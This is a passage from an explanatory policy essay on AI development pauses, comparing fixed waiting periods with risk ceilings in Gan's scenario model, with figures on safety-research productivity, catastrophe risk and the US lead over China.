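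Amodei's proposal is partly adaptive, because an agency could extend the wait. A fully adaptive version would also let the agency shorten the wait when the evidence was good, which would give developers a reason to finish their tests early.

### Promising both safety and a maximum delay

An adaptive limit can delay a technology for a very long time if the evidence stays bad. Governments that worry about foreign rivals may also want to limit that delay. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan asks whether a regulator can promise both a ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe and a deadline for development. The answer depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

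The figures below are one scenario's assumptions or their consequences, not estimates. The scenario uses the same AI Futures Project example as Gan's model of three racing laboratories, with 18 months of development at full speed and a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. It allows up to 12 months of delay, so development may take at most 30 months. The maximum hazard is 0.0492 a month for the three companies together, or about 0.016 a month for each.

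Without any safety research, merely operating the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger 5.8 times. If a laboratory put all its computing power into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the work would take at least 17.2 months. That fits into 30 months if research is as productive as the scenario assumes. It would still fit if productivity were as low as 0.57 (17.2/30) of the assumed value.

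If research were half as productive as assumed, the laboratory would need more than 34 months, and the regulator would have to miss its deadline or accept a ceiling at least two-thirds higher. Cutting the permitted delay from 12 months to 7 would raise the minimum productivity for the original ceiling from 0.57 to 0.69.

The assumed productivity is a guess. Gan chose the value at which a 12-month pause lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 40 per cent, relying on the AI Futures Project's judgement of what a system of safety assessments could achieve. The 0.57 depends less on the 75 per cent. If the risk at full speed were 25 or 5 per cent, Gan would lower the ceiling in proportion, and the minimum would stay the same.

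Even a productivity of 0.57 may not be enough, because a laboratory that puts everything into safety research can't develop new models. Gan therefore constructs a plan in which the laboratory does only safety research for the first 12 months, then develops its models at the original pace, a year late. Computing power quadruples each year in the scenario, so the same development takes an eighth of the laboratory's computing power instead of half, and the rest goes to safety research.

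This plan fulfils both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed value, which is 21 per cent above the minimum. At 0.69, the risk of catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at full speed. The 75 per cent figure is based on the full assumed productivity, so the comparison probably understates the plan's benefit. Neither figure includes any danger after the final model is complete.

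Under the plan, customers get no service for 30 months and lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received over five years. Better evidence about safety research would shorten the wait. If the regulator knew that research was as productive as the scenario assumes, the laboratory could begin with 7.5 months of safety research, and customers would lose only 4.1 per cent.

The plan also depends on lessons from early models remaining useful for later ones. If half of that knowledge is lost as models improve, research would have to be more productive than the scenario assumes, and delaying part of the wait can make sense. In one of Gan's comparisons, half the knowledge is lost but research on the strongest models is three times as productive as research on the first. A single 12-month pause then works best after about nine months of development, when it leaves a 27 per cent risk of catastrophe,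 compared with 30 per cent if the pause comes at the start. If all knowledge carries over, pausing at the start is best and leaves a 15 per cent risk in the original scenario.

The 12-month limit comes from the AI Futures Project's estimate that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading country stopped advancing. The same group estimates the current lead at four to eight months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't learn from American models. ChinaTalk therefore argues that holding back releases may reduce the US lead only slightly, because if American companies kept new models private for another six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of models to learn from.

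That argument doesn't apply to a wait like Anthropic's, during which a company may sell a model but its own researchers may not use it to improve the next one. Rivals could learn from the model as soon as it went on sale. Postponing the release until the wait ended would remove the rivals' advantage and give evaluators a result before any customer used the model.

Gan's analysis also shows that choosing a fixed waiting period instead of a risk ceiling makes the delay easier to predict but gives up a limit on the remaining danger, which then depends on how much researchers learn during the wait. A ceiling limits the danger, but the delay lasts as long as the research takes. A regulator that promises both and can't rule out a productivity below 0.57 needs to say in advance which promise it will give up if it can't keep both.
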